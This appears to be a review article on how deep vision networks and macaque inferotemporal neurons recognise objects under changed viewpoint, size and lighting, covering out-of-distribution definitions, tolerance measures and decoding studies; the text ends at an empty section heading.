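# How Well Deep Vision Models Recognise Objects Under New Viewpoints, Sizes and Lighting

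## What counts as a change of viewpoint, size or lighting, and when it is out of distribution

Object recognition is the task of naming the objects in a picture. The standard tools are deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled or captioned images. A trained network may name a chair correctly in an ordinary photograph but miss the same chair when it lies on its side, stands at the far end of a hall or is lit from below. These pictures differ in *viewing condition*, which is the viewpoint, apparent size and lighting under which the camera records the object.

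Most of the research uses two network designs. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture and combines their responses, layer by layer, into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on every other. Either can process the images in a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text and answers in text or by matching the two. CLIP, an early VLM from OpenAI, matches pictures to captions. Many of the networks studied were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose usual training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories.

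### How object, camera and light make the picture

Take a wooden chair on a bare floor with one lamp above it. The brightness of any pixel on the chair depends on three things, as Nayar (2025), in *Radiometry and Reflectance*, sets out: the illumination, the orientation of the surface at that point, and its reflectance, meaning how the material sends light that arrives from one direction off in another. For a single small lamp, the light that reaches a patch of surface is

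$E = J\cos\theta / r^2$

where $J$ is the strength of the lamp, $r$ its distance and $\theta$ the angle by which the patch tilts away from it. A seat that faces the lamp squarely receives the full amount, a seat tilted by 60° receives half, and a surface edge-on to the lamp receives none. Put the lamp on the floor and the seat goes dark while its underside lights up, with chair and camera exactly where they were.

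When the camera moves back to twice the distance, the chair covers a quarter of the pixels but is about as bright as before. Nayar shows that the brightness of a surface in the image does not depend on its distance from the camera, because each pixel gathers light from a larger patch but less light from each point on it, and the two effects cancel. The chair also loses detail, since a thin slat in the backrest may now be narrower than a pixel.

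An *in-plane rotation* turns the picture itself, so every surface that was visible stays visible. Turning a photograph of the front of the chair, for example, cannot reveal the underside of the seat. An *in-depth rotation* turns the chair or moves the camera round it, so some surfaces disappear and others come into view. These two kinds of in-depth rotation differ slightly in their effect on lighting. Turning the chair under a fixed lamp changes $\theta$ for nearly every surface, and therefore the shading, while moving the camera does not change the light on the chair.

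Computer graphics can control viewpoint, size and lighting through the inputs to one function. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, produced their test images with a renderer whose inputs are three rotation angles, three position coordinates (one of which sets the distance to the camera), a 3D model of the object, the lighting and a background. If only one input changes, any difference in the picture comes from that input.

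Most of these inputs vary continuously, so one object can cast an infinite number of different images. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) calls this the core problem of recognition. *Face Recognition* (Moses, Adini and Ullman, 1994) used a database of faces with separately controlled light, viewing position and expression. It compared the images through edge maps and similar representations that many researchers considered insensitive to lighting. Two pictures of one face under different light or from different directions almost always differed more than pictures of two different people. A system that looks for the most similar stored picture will therefore often pick the wrong person.

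### Invariance, equivariance and robustness

An output is *invariant* to a change if it stays exactly the same. If a network gives a chair the same score for "chair" at every distance, that score is invariant to size. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* gives an everyday example from human vision. As a person walks towards an object, its image on the retina grows, but the person still perceives the same object. Neuroscientists also use a graded version of this idea, called tolerance.

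An internal response is *equivariant* if it changes in a predictable way when the viewing condition changes. For example, when a photograph is turned by 30°, some quantity inside the network shifts by a corresponding amount. A network can have equivariant responses in its middle layers and an invariant label at the end, so its answers don't always reveal whether its internal responses are equivariant or invariant. VLMs often do badly when asked how an object is turned, and one explanation was that their image encoders, the parts that convert a picture into numbers, discard the angle. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) tested this by fitting a linear regression to the encoders' output, and recovered the angle from information spread over tens of thousands of features. This rules out invariance but doesn't establish strict equivariance, which requires a rule for how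 the whole response changes.

Recognition needs *selectivity*, a stronger response to some objects than to others, as well as invariance. A program that answers "chair" to every picture is perfectly invariant, but it cannot tell objects apart. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, give the example of a network unit that responds to a Ford Thunderbird but not to other cars, and responds about equally to its front and side views.

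A model is *robust* to a change in viewing conditions to the extent that it still names objects correctly after the change. When a chair tips over, the model's score for "chair" may fall from 0.95 to 0.60. The score is then far from invariant, but the model still recognises the chair if "chair" remains its top answer.

### Blur, backgrounds and misleading correlations

A test image is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same mix of objects and viewing conditions as the training images, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it contains objects, viewing conditions or combinations of them that the training images lacked. For a network trained only on upright chairs, a new photograph of an upright chair is in-distribution and one of a toppled chair is OOD. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings of OOD (transformed, related, complement and synthetic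 distributions) and warn that people may mistake progress on one kind of OOD data for progress in general.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between *semantic shift*, where images show categories that were absent from training, and *covariate shift*, where the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. A familiar object seen in a new way, such as a toppled chair, is a case of covariate shift. The definition fits extreme views less well, because some of them hide the evidence needed to identify the object. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from directly below could be any sort of car, and an error on such an image hardly reflects a fault in the network.

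Blur and noise are also covariate shifts, but they act on the finished image. They disturb local texture and leave the object's overall layout in place, whereas a new pose changes the layout. Blur is also easier to bring into the training distribution, because a few lines of code can blur a million training photographs. Doing this for toppled chairs requires new photographs or good 3D models, and in 2022 Abbas and Deny judged both impractical at the scale of the largest training sets.

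Changing the background can change a network's answer even when the object's own pixels stay the same. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects within the image plane, the weaker of their 38 networks did better if the background stayed upright, while the best did better if it rotated with the object. They suggest that weak networks rely on the upright background, while the mismatch between object and background makes strong ones less accurate.

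Backgrounds make a test misleading when they vary with the object's category. Pinto and colleagues built a deliberately simple model, a bank of filters resembling the first stage of visual cortex, with no mechanism for handling changes in position, size or pose. On Caltech101, then a standard test with 102 categories of photographs, it scored 61% after 15 training images per category and 67% after 30, as good as the best systems of the day. They then tested it on telling cars from planes in rendered images with varied position, size and pose. As the variation grew, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. The photographs had been easier than they looked because people had framed them and their backgrounds varied with the category.

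*Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such misleading correlations from a gap in viewing conditions. If every boat in the training set floats on water, a network can learn to identify boats by the water. But when all the training objects stand upright, their orientation doesn't help to tell them apart, so the network has no false clue to unlearn and only lacks examples of other orientations.

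Ordinary photographs mix all of these factors, so much of the evidence comes from rendered scenes. For example, *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) combines 2,618 3D models from 560 ImageNet categories with a renderer that varies nine factors independently: four for the camera (azimuth, elevation, distance and roll), three for the light and two for the background colour.

### The grid of objects and viewing conditions

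Suppose every training picture of a Ford Thunderbird shows its front, and every training picture of a Mitsubishi Lancer shows its side. Madan and colleagues ask whether a network that learns from these pictures will recognise the Thunderbird from the side. The training pictures include the Thunderbird and include side views, but none shows the Thunderbird from the side.

This generalises to a grid with one row per object and one column per viewing condition. Sakai and colleagues write $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of categories, $\mathcal{N}$ for the set of conditions and $\mathcal{I}$ for the cells that supply training images, with at least one such cell in every row and every column. All remaining cells are OOD. The *data diversity* of the training set is the share of cells it fills:

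$\#(\mathcal{I}) \,/\, \#(\mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{N})$

One of their datasets has ten car models rendered in ten orientations, which gives 100 cells, one for each combination. Training on 50 of them gives a data diversity of 0.5. The other 50 are OOD, even though the network has trained on every car and every orientation. New images from the training cells are used to measure in-distribution accuracy, and images from the other 50 are used to measure OOD accuracy.

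The number of training images stays fixed as diversity rises, because otherwise a network might improve just from having more images. For the cars, the total is 3,400. Spread evenly, that is 170 images per cell with 20 cells filled, 68 with 50 and about 38 with 90. Experiments on such grids show how well networks recognise objects in the empty cells.

The tester decides where one cell ends and the next begins. Madan and colleagues divide a quarter-turn around a car into five columns of 18° each, so views at 17° and 19° count as different conditions even though the pictures are nearly identical. A test is also milder when every column has some gaps than when a whole column has no training images, because the network has then still trained on other cars at the missing angles.

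### Is an upside-down car out of distribution?

The tester chose the training images for the grid, and so knows which conditions are out of distribution. When a commercial VLM is trained on billions of images that its developer has not disclosed, a tester can't be sure whether a picture of a car on its roof is out of distribution.

Without access to the training images, one can only guess whether the picture of the overturned car is in-distribution. The argument that it is in-distribution is that the web is full of accident photographs, and billions of images must include some overturned cars. The argument that it is OOD is that such pictures are a tiny share of the total, and perhaps none shows this model of car on its roof, from above, at dusk. The two arguments also use cells of different widths. As the cells narrow, the share of new photographs that count as OOD rises from almost none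 to all.

"Upside-down car" is ambiguous. It can mean an ordinary photograph rotated by 180°, which is an in-plane rotation and puts the sky at the bottom, or an overturned car photographed from above, which is an in-depth rotation and brings the axles and exhaust into view. *RotBench* (2025) tested in-plane rotation, but it asked models to name the rotation, not the object. GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, were right on more than 70% of upside-down images and nearly always right on upright ones, while every model had trouble telling 90° from 270°. The paper's explanation for the upright result is that training images were probably mostly upright. This is plausible, but it is an inference about the training data from how the models behaved.

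Lin and colleagues conclude that the boundary of the training distribution is ill-defined for VLMs, so their benchmark instead counts an object as OOD if it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form, and so presumably got little weight in training. To find such cases, they ran two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, and marked an image as hard when both gave the true label a low score or ranked a wrong label above it. Most of the ten VLMs they tested were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard cases than on ordinary ones. For open models they could also check the overlap with training data, and they report it as negligible for 49 of 50. For closed models the only evidence was the drop in accuracy, and that argument is partly circular because the images were chosen for being hard for two other models. They may have been difficult for reasons other than being rare in training.

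CLIP's developers never released its full training set, so *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) estimated the overlap by comparing test images with a public subset of it, and found enough that CLIP's scores on natural photographs were probably inflated. By contrast, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) retrained models without the training images most similar to the tests, and found that they lost little accuracy.

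Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found a reason why the deletion had so little effect. It had removed near-copies of the test images but left about 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions in the training data. So they trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural photographs, excluding renditions as far as their filter could ensure. This model scored 17.8% on cleaned-up tests of renditions, against 39.6% for a model trained on an equally large random sample of the original mix, but did slightly better than the other model on natural photographs. By the same logic, making overturned cars OOD would require deleting all images of overturned cars, not just one accident photograph. The experiment was about artistic style, so the size of the effect may well differ for viewpoint.

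Whether a picture is out of distribution therefore depends on the model's training set. A tilted photograph is in-distribution for Noisy Student, whose training included artificially rotated copies, but may not be for SWAG, whose training used only cropping and flipping. A tester without the training set can still photograph or render a car upright and on its roof, keeping the background, distance and light the same, and compare the model's accuracy in the two positions. The tester can then say how many points accuracy falls when cars lie on their roofs, but not whether the training images lacked such cars, contained too few of them, or contained plenty that the model failed to learn from.

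### Reading an accuracy drop

The *accuracy drop* is accuracy in the familiar condition minus accuracy in the changed condition, in percentage points. A model that recognises 95% of upright chairs and 70% of toppled ones has a drop of 25 points.

The drop in accuracy can be misleading on its own. A fall from 99% to 84% and a fall from 50% to 35% are both drops of 15 points, but the first model has lost about 15% of its correct answers and the second 30%. A model that is right 10% of the time in both conditions has no drop, but it isn't robust in any useful sense. Drops are easiest to interpret when the starting accuracy is close to perfect. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), four of five vision networks named all 51 upright objects correctly and the fifth missed one, so the change in pose caused nearly all the errors on the unusual poses.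 Abbas and Deny similarly kept only objects that ResNet-50, a common network, classified correctly more than 90% of the time when the objects were within 10° of upright.

Chance accuracy also limits how far a score can fall. In a two-way choice between cars and planes, guessing scores 50%, so a model that starts at 60% can hardly drop by more than 10 points. Beating chance is often too easy a test. On Caltech101, chance was below 1%, yet Pinto and colleagues got about 16% from a simple classifier working on raw grey pixels.

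The choice of familiar condition matters just as much. Abbas and Deny tested their networks on photographs taken by people walking round everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that mostly show objects in their usual poses. The networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 was itself 10.4 points lower than on the original ImageNet. Measured from the original, the drop would have been about three times as large, and most of it would not have come from the change of viewpoint.

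*Effective robustness*, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues report alongside plain accuracy, is one way to take the starting point into account. When each model's accuracy on the changed images is plotted against its accuracy on the standard test, models trained in the same way fall roughly on a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line for networks trained on ImageNet, so a model that does better on the changed images merely because it is better at everything does not score higher.

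## How neuroscientists measure tolerance in the visual cortex

Monkeys and people recognise a familiar object in a fraction of a second, even in an image they have never seen before. Neuroscientists have long studied this tolerance by recording how single neurons in monkeys respond when viewing conditions change. The same measures can be applied to artificial networks, because a unit's response to a picture, like a neuron's, can be expressed as a number.

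### From V1 to inferotemporal cortex

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and then to V2, V4 and finally the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last mainly visual stage. Each area responds about 10 ms after the one before it (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012, *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*). About 100 ms after a picture appears, much of IT already responds differently to different pictures. Damage to IT can leave a monkey able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart.

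A neuron responds only to light from a limited part of the visual field, its receptive field. Researchers measure its width in degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2°). *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* puts typical widths at 0.5–2° in V1 near the centre of gaze, 2–10° in V4 and 10–30° in IT. A V1 neuron responds to something like a short edge at one angle in one place, whereas an IT neuron responds to a fairly complex combination of features almost anywhere in a large region.

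Selectivity is easy to build without tolerance. A program could store one photograph of a chair and compare every new image with it, pixel by pixel. It would reject every other object, but it would also reject the same chair photographed from a step further back. A program that answers "chair" to every picture has tolerance but no selectivity, and is equally useless.

DiCarlo and colleagues use geometry to describe why it is hard to tell objects apart while tolerating changes in their appearance. The firing rates of 100 neurons can be treated as the coordinates of one point in a 100-dimensional space. As a chair turns or recedes, the rates change and the point moves, and the points for all possible images of the chair form a surface. The images of a cup form another. In the retina and V1, the two surfaces are strongly curved and tangled, like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, so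 no flat boundary can separate them. By IT, they are flatter and further apart, and a flat boundary is enough. The intermediate stages can't add information about the object, but they put it into a form that is easier to use.

### Three measures on a small table

Suppose three neurons respond to a chair, a cup and a shoe, first nearby and then far away. The invented firing rates below are in spikes per second.

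| Neuron | Near: chair, cup, shoe | Far: chair, cup, shoe | Constancy of rate | Tuning correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 20, 10 | 20, 10, 5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 22, 20, 18 | 18, 20, 22 | 0.93 | −1 |
| C | 10, 20, 40 | 5, 10, 20 | 0.67 | 1 |

*Constancy of rate* is the extent to which a neuron fires at the same rate when the viewing condition changes. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, call it absolute tolerance and compute it for each object as

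$1 - \dfrac{R_{max} - R_{min}}{R_{max} + R_{min}}$

where $R_{max}$ and $R_{min}$ are the neuron's highest and lowest rates for that object across conditions. They then average over objects. Neuron A fires at 40 for the near chair and 20 for the far one, which gives 1 − 20/60 = 0.67, and the other two objects give the same value. Neuron B scores 0.9 for the chair and the shoe and 1 for the cup, an average of 0.93.

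*Tuning correlation* is the correlation between a neuron's responses to a set of objects before and after a change in viewing conditions. Suppose a chair and a shoe are moved farther away. Neuron A's responses to both objects halve, so its correlation is 1. Neuron B responds slightly more to the chair than to the shoe when they are near and slightly less when they are far, so its correlation is −1. Neuron B's firing rate changes less than neuron A's, but anyone who used it to tell chairs from shoes would mistake one for the other once the objects moved away.

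The third measure applies to a whole population of neurons. A *linear decoder* multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The experimenter fits the weights and threshold to responses in one condition and tests the decoder in another. Suppose a decoder fitted to near objects must tell the chair from the shoe when they are far away. With neuron A alone, the natural threshold is 25, halfway between its near responses of 40 and 10. The far chair produces only 20, so the decoder classifies both far objects as shoes and is right half the time, no better than chance. With neuron B alone, it gets both wrong. If the decoder instead combines neuron A, with a weight of +1, and neuron C, with a weight of −1, and uses a threshold of zero, the near chair gives 30 and the near shoe −30, while the far chair gives 15 and the far shoe −15. The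 decoder classifies all four correctly, even though both neurons' firing rates are halved for the far objects.

A population can therefore support recognition at any distance even if none of its neurons fires at a constant rate. Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter*, tested this idea with recordings and simulations. They recorded from 68 IT neurons in two monkeys while a star, a triangle and a cross appeared alone or together in three positions. Linear decoders could identify which shapes were present, wherever they were. In the simulations, some neurons ranked the objects in the same order at every position, even if their overall rate rose and fell. Others had similar response profiles, but skewed so that the object with the strongest response changed with position. The decoders needed a stable ranking but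 not a stable rate, which could even do harm by removing information about where each object was. The decoders were trained on every position on which they were later tested, so the study leaves open how well they would perform under a new condition.

A single neuron's response can also be ambiguous when the population's response is not. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports that most recording sites in V4 respond more strongly to natural texture than to noise, but a change in contrast can cancel the difference. One site's response therefore can't show whether the texture or the contrast has changed. Once the researchers had removed the direction in population space that corresponded to contrast, a linear decoder reliably distinguished low-contrast texture from high-contrast noise. *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior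 Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates* (Majaj, Hong and colleagues, 2015) reports that weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predicted how well people did on 64 recognition tests with varied views of objects.

### Size, viewpoint and lighting in single neurons

Strict invariance is rare in IT. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) point out that in earlier recordings, IT responses often fell as an object moved away from the centre of the receptive field.

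Tolerance to size varies greatly from neuron to neuron. In *Size and position invariance of neuronal responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Ito, Tamura and colleagues (1995) identified the visual features needed to activate each neuron in the front part of IT, then varied their size. Of these neurons, 21% responded over a range of more than four octaves, so the largest effective stimulus was over 16 times as wide as the smallest. Another 43% responded over less than two octaves, a factor of four. Brain scans of people also show tolerance to size, though at the coarser scale of brain regions. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, a region specialised for faces responded more to faces than to objects whether the pictures spanned 6.75° or 2.25°, and a region specialised for scenes likewise kept its preference for scenes.

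The classic recordings on viewpoint tolerance come from Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1995), in *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*. They trained two monkeys to recognise unfamiliar computer-generated objects, some like bent wire and some like lumpy blobs, among 60 to 120 similar distractors. After long training, the monkeys could recognise the main test objects from any direction with at least 95% accuracy. Of 970 IT neurons, 796 responded to visual stimuli. Sixty-one were tuned to one or two views of a particular object, and only three responded to a particular object from every viewpoint.

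The response of a view-tuned neuron followed a bell curve around its best view, with a standard deviation of about 29°, so the response above baseline falls to about 61% of its peak at 29° from that view and to 14% at 58°. The monkeys nevertheless recognised the objects from all sides. Logothetis and colleagues favour the explanation that several neurons, each tuned to a different view, cover the object together, and they found neurons tuned to different views for some heavily trained objects. Booth and Rolls (1998) reported IT neurons that respond to familiar objects across different views.

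The same neurons tolerated changes in size better. All nine of the view-tuned neurons that Logothetis and colleagues tested kept responding as the object grew or shrank, and three of them also tolerated shifts in position. One responded equally strongly to the same object at 1° and 6° wide. Fewer neurons tolerated in-plane rotation. Of 11 tested, eight changed their response with the angle and only one was clearly invariant.

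Lighting has had much less attention in this group of studies. DiCarlo and colleagues cite Vogels and Biederman (2002) as evidence that IT neurons often keep their preferences among objects under small to moderate changes in illumination. Most other relevant recordings changed the contrast or brightness of the whole picture, which is a weaker test than moving the light source because the shadows and shading stay in place. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports one such test. Decoders did best with neurons from the area furthest along the rat's visual pathway, whether the objects varied in position, size, rotation or luminance. The advantage over V1 was statistically significant for position, size and rotation, but the paper does not list luminance among the significant cases.

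Showing that tolerance grows along the pathway requires running the same test at two stages. Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, did this for V4 and IT in monkeys. The two populations were about equally good at telling natural images apart, but scrambling the images affected IT much more, which suggests that its neurons depend more on how features fit together. IT was also better at telling objects apart across changes in position, size and background, because the firing rates of single IT neurons changed less and the order of their responses to different objects was more consistent within the receptive field. DiCarlo and colleagues report that decoders using a few hundred IT neurons generalised almost perfectly to shifts of up to 3° and to objects from a third to three times the original size.

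### A balanced comparison of four changes

The nine neurons from Logothetis and colleagues seem to tolerate changes in size better than rotation, but the comparison is not fair because nobody had checked that a sixfold change in size changed the image as much as a 30° turn. If an experimenter shrinks objects slightly and turns them a long way, neurons will look more tolerant to size for that reason alone.

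Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, dealt with this by matching the changes by how much they altered the pixels. They used ten rendered objects on a black background: four animals, four cars, a motorbike and a shoe. They took the view in which each object looked longest, scaled it to 5.5°, and turned it in depth by 30° and by 75°. They added up the absolute differences in brightness between the original picture and each turned one. Then they shifted, shrank or rotated the original picture within the image plane until the total difference was the same. The size of the shift, shrinkage or rotation varied from object to object, and the table gives the averages.

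| Change | Small version | Large version | Neurons with significant tuning correlation, large version | Decoder accuracy, four dissimilar objects | Decoder accuracy, four cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.87× | 0.71× | 51 of 127 | 82% | 43% |
| Position | 0.9° | 2.7° | 57 of 127 | 66% | 43% |
| In-plane rotation | 11° | 40° | 38 of 127 | 50% | 32% |
| In-depth rotation | 30° | 75° | 35 of 127 | 43% | 29% |

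The 127 neurons came from the IT cortex of two monkeys, which kept their gaze on a dot while each picture appeared eight times, for 200 ms each time. For small changes, tuning correlations didn't differ significantly between size, position, in-plane rotation and in-depth rotation. For large changes, they were weaker for both kinds of rotation than for size and position. The difference was mostly in how many neurons passed the significance test. Among those that passed, the average correlation was 0.78 for size, 0.79 for position, 0.76 for in-plane rotation and 0.69 for in-depth rotation.

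Ratan Murty and Arun also trained a linear decoder on the original pictures and tested it on the changed ones, and vice versa. With all ten objects, its accuracy stayed above the chance level of 10% for every type of change, but was again lower for large rotations than for large changes in size or position. The last two columns of the table show how much the choice of objects matters. For the four cars turned in depth, the decoder did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

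Tolerance to rotation also came later. For large changes, decoding across size was most accurate about 100 ms after the picture appeared, and decoding across position at 120 ms. Decoding across in-plane and in-depth rotation peaked later still. To check this order, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of neurons. In-depth rotation peaked after size in 96% of the samples and after position in 84%, while in-plane rotation peaked after position in 78%. The evidence is therefore strongest for a difference between size and rotation. For the four cars alone, the order changed, and decoding across in-plane rotation peaked at 100 ms, before size and position at 120 ms. When the researchers instead timed the tuning correlations of single neurons, the differences in peak time were not significant.

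Neurons that tolerated one kind of change tended to tolerate others. If tolerance to size and tolerance to position were unrelated, 23 of the 127 neurons should have shown both, but 31 did.

Ratan Murty and Arun then ran the same pictures through VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. They picked the layer whose pattern of similarities between objects best matched that in IT. Its units, like the neurons, had higher tuning correlations for size and position than for either rotation. Raw pixels, a model of V1 and the network's second layer showed a different pattern, so the order in IT isn't simply a feature of the pictures. The researchers conclude that rotation is computationally harder, but concede that equal change in pixels may not mean equal change in the signals that reach IT. The match with the network is less surprising for position than for size, because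 a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, which helps it tolerate changes in position.

### Are selective neurons less tolerant?

One might expect a neuron that responds only to a rare combination of features to recognise that combination anywhere. Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, found the opposite. They showed 213 pictures to two monkeys, recorded from 94 IT neurons, and measured selectivity by *sparseness*:

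$S = \dfrac{1 - \left(\sum r_i/n\right)^2 / \left(\sum r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$

Here $r_i$ is the response to the $i$-th of $n$ objects. A neuron that responds equally to all objects has a sparseness of 0, and one that responds to a single object has a sparseness of 1. To measure tolerance, the researchers took an object that drove the neuron strongly, moved it, resized it, lowered its contrast or put a second object beside it, and checked how well the neuron maintained its response. Sparseness correlated negatively with all four kinds of tolerance, with coefficients between −0.3 and −0.46. The least selective neurons had receptive fields more than twice as wide, on average, as the most selective ones.

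Zhivago and Arun recorded from 99 neurons while showing eight white silhouettes, each at four sizes, four positions and four orientations. They also made series of shapes that changed gradually from one silhouette into another. Neurons that were sharply tuned along one series tended to be sharply tuned along the others. In another 28 neurons, those that were more selective for shape were also more selective for texture, with a correlation of 0.68. These results suggest that some neurons are sharply tuned in every respect, and that sensitivity to size or position is part of the same tendency.

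They then computed tolerance in two ways from the same recordings. When they used constancy of rate, they found an even stronger trade-off than Zoccolan and colleagues had, with sparseness correlating at −0.81 with tolerance to size, −0.77 with position and −0.85 with orientation. When they used tuning correlation, the correlations were positive, at +0.55, +0.39 and +0.33. The invented neurons in the first table show how this can happen. For near objects, neuron A has a sparseness of 0.33 and neuron B has 0.01, so A is more selective. A's rate is less constant than B's, but A keeps its preferences much better.

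Both sets of figures probably overstate the effect. A broadly tuned neuron responds almost equally to all objects, so random variation between trials can easily change how it ranks them and lower its tuning correlation. When Zhivago and Arun corrected for this, the positive correlations shrank to 0.31, 0.26 and 0.23 but remained significant. The constancy formula, in contrast, lowers the scores of sparse neurons. If a neuron fires at 0 spikes per second for a shape at one size and 1 at another, it scores 0 for that shape, even though it hardly responds to the shape at either size. Sparse neurons have many such shapes, which may be why the trade-off looked stronger here than in the earlier study, which used one effective object per neuron.

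Zoccolan and colleagues had also roughly checked whether neurons kept their preferences, by comparing responses to the effective object with responses to one that hardly drove the neuron. Changes in size never reversed the preference in highly selective neurons, and did so in 4% of cases in weakly selective ones. Highly selective neurons did slightly worse than weakly selective ones when position changed (15% against 7%) and when contrast changed (23% against 14%). Most of the reversals were small and seemed to occur where both responses had almost vanished, which suggests noise more than a real change of preference.

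The two groups therefore agree that the firing rates of selective neurons change more, but they otherwise measured different things. Zoccolan and colleagues chose constancy of rate because it shows what a single neuron can contribute without further processing. If the brain combines signals from many neurons, the ranking of objects is more relevant, according to simulations by Li and colleagues. On that measure, the evidence from Zhivago and Arun modestly favours the selective neurons.

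### How experience shapes tolerance

The image of an object changes whenever the object or the viewer moves, but the object itself usually stays the same. Two images that arrive in quick succession therefore usually show the same object, and a brain could learn to treat them alike without anyone naming the object. If so, an experimenter should be able to reduce tolerance by showing different objects in quick succession.

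*Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* used pairs of images, each shown for 100 ms, with an object about 2° in size in one image and about 4° in the other. In normal pairs, both images showed the same object, which should build tolerance to size. In swapped pairs, the images showed different objects, which should make those objects harder to tell apart across sizes. The study found that changes in IT neurons predicted the changes in recognition. Its design came from earlier work on monkeys, including *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, which found that the kind of experience already shown to alter tolerance to position in IT also altered tolerance to size.

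The recordings by Logothetis and colleagues also suggest that learning plays a part. The neurons they recorded were tuned to objects that had meant nothing to the monkeys before training. When a monkey could recognise an object only from certain directions, the researchers never found a neuron selective for the views it could not recognise. Of the 169 neurons that responded more to wire objects than to anything else, 133 came from the monkey that had trained almost entirely on wire objects, though with only two animals that could be a coincidence. The monkeys' behaviour is stronger evidence. Over a few sessions without feedback, they became much better at recognising objects rotated in the image plane. Their performance on in-depth rotation hardly changed in as many as 15 sessions. An in-depth rotation brings new surfaces into view, and repeated exposure to familiar surfaces may not help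 much with new ones.

Learning could also explain the order in the balanced comparison. A monkey sees objects at new sizes and positions whenever it walks or moves its eyes, but it seldom sees a cow on its side. VGG-16 learned from photographs with a similar bias. So rotation may be harder to compute, or both the monkeys and the network may have had less practice with it. Researchers could settle this by training a network on equal amounts of all four changes.

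### Using these measures on a network

Testers can apply the same measures to network units, and some later studies give each unit such an invariance score. To compare different changes, testers should first match the size of the changes, for example by total pixel difference, and include a large version of each, since the small changes in the balanced comparison produced almost identical tuning correlations. Running the same analysis on the raw pixels and an early layer also helps, because a pattern that already appears there comes from the pictures rather than the network's later processing.

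The objects should include some that look alike, because a test with only dissimilar objects could make a fragile network look robust. Four cars gave a far harder test than a car, an animal, a motorbike and a shoe. For each unit, the tester should report selectivity, constancy of rate and tuning correlation together, because any one of them can be high in a unit that is useless for recognition. Units that give the same output for every object need separate treatment because their tuning correlation is undefined.

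A neuron's response to the same picture varies between presentations, whereas a network unit's usually does not, so comparisons between the two should allow for this variation. In the balanced comparison, the similarities between pictures in the chosen layer of VGG-16 correlated at 0.71 with those in IT. The realistic maximum was 0.92 rather than 1, because that was the correlation between two halves of the IT data after correction.

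Decoders need the most care because what they measure depends on how they are trained. A decoder trained on a network's responses to upright chairs and tested on its responses to toppled ones measures whether recognition carries over to the new condition. If it is trained on both, it measures only whether the responses still contain the information needed to identify the chair. Running both tests helps to locate a failure. If only the second decoder succeeds, the responses to toppled chairs still contain that information, but in a form that a rule learned from upright chairs cannot use.

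## Objects seen from unfamiliar viewpoints

Anyone can undo an in-plane rotation without knowing what the picture shows. If a point lies at $(x, y)$ relative to the centre, turning the picture by an angle $\theta$ moves it to

$x' = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \quad y' = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$

and these formulas hold for every point in every picture.

An in-depth rotation has no such general formula. Suppose an object turns by $\theta$ about a vertical axis in front of a distant camera. A point at horizontal position $X$ and depth $Z$ then appears at

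$x' = X\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta$

The first picture shows each point's sideways position $X$ but not its depth $Z$. In a photograph of a chair from the front, the middle of the backrest appears directly above the middle of the seat's front edge, although it is about 40 cm further back. If the chair turns by 30°, the two points end up 20 cm apart sideways (40 × sin 30°). If a life-size cardboard photograph of the chair turned instead, they would stay in line. The chair and the cardboard look the same before the turn but different after it, so nobody can work out the second picture from the first without knowing the object's shape.

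Turning an object in depth also foreshortens it. A bus 12 m long and 2.5 m wide takes up 12 m across the picture when the camera faces its side. After a turn of 60°, the side takes up only 6 m (12 × cos 60°) and the front adds about 2.2 m (2.5 × sin 60°). After 90°, the picture shows only the front, including the windscreen and headlights, which weren't visible in the first picture. To recognise the bus from this angle, a network must have learned from other pictures what the front of a bus looks like.

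### How photographers narrow the range of views

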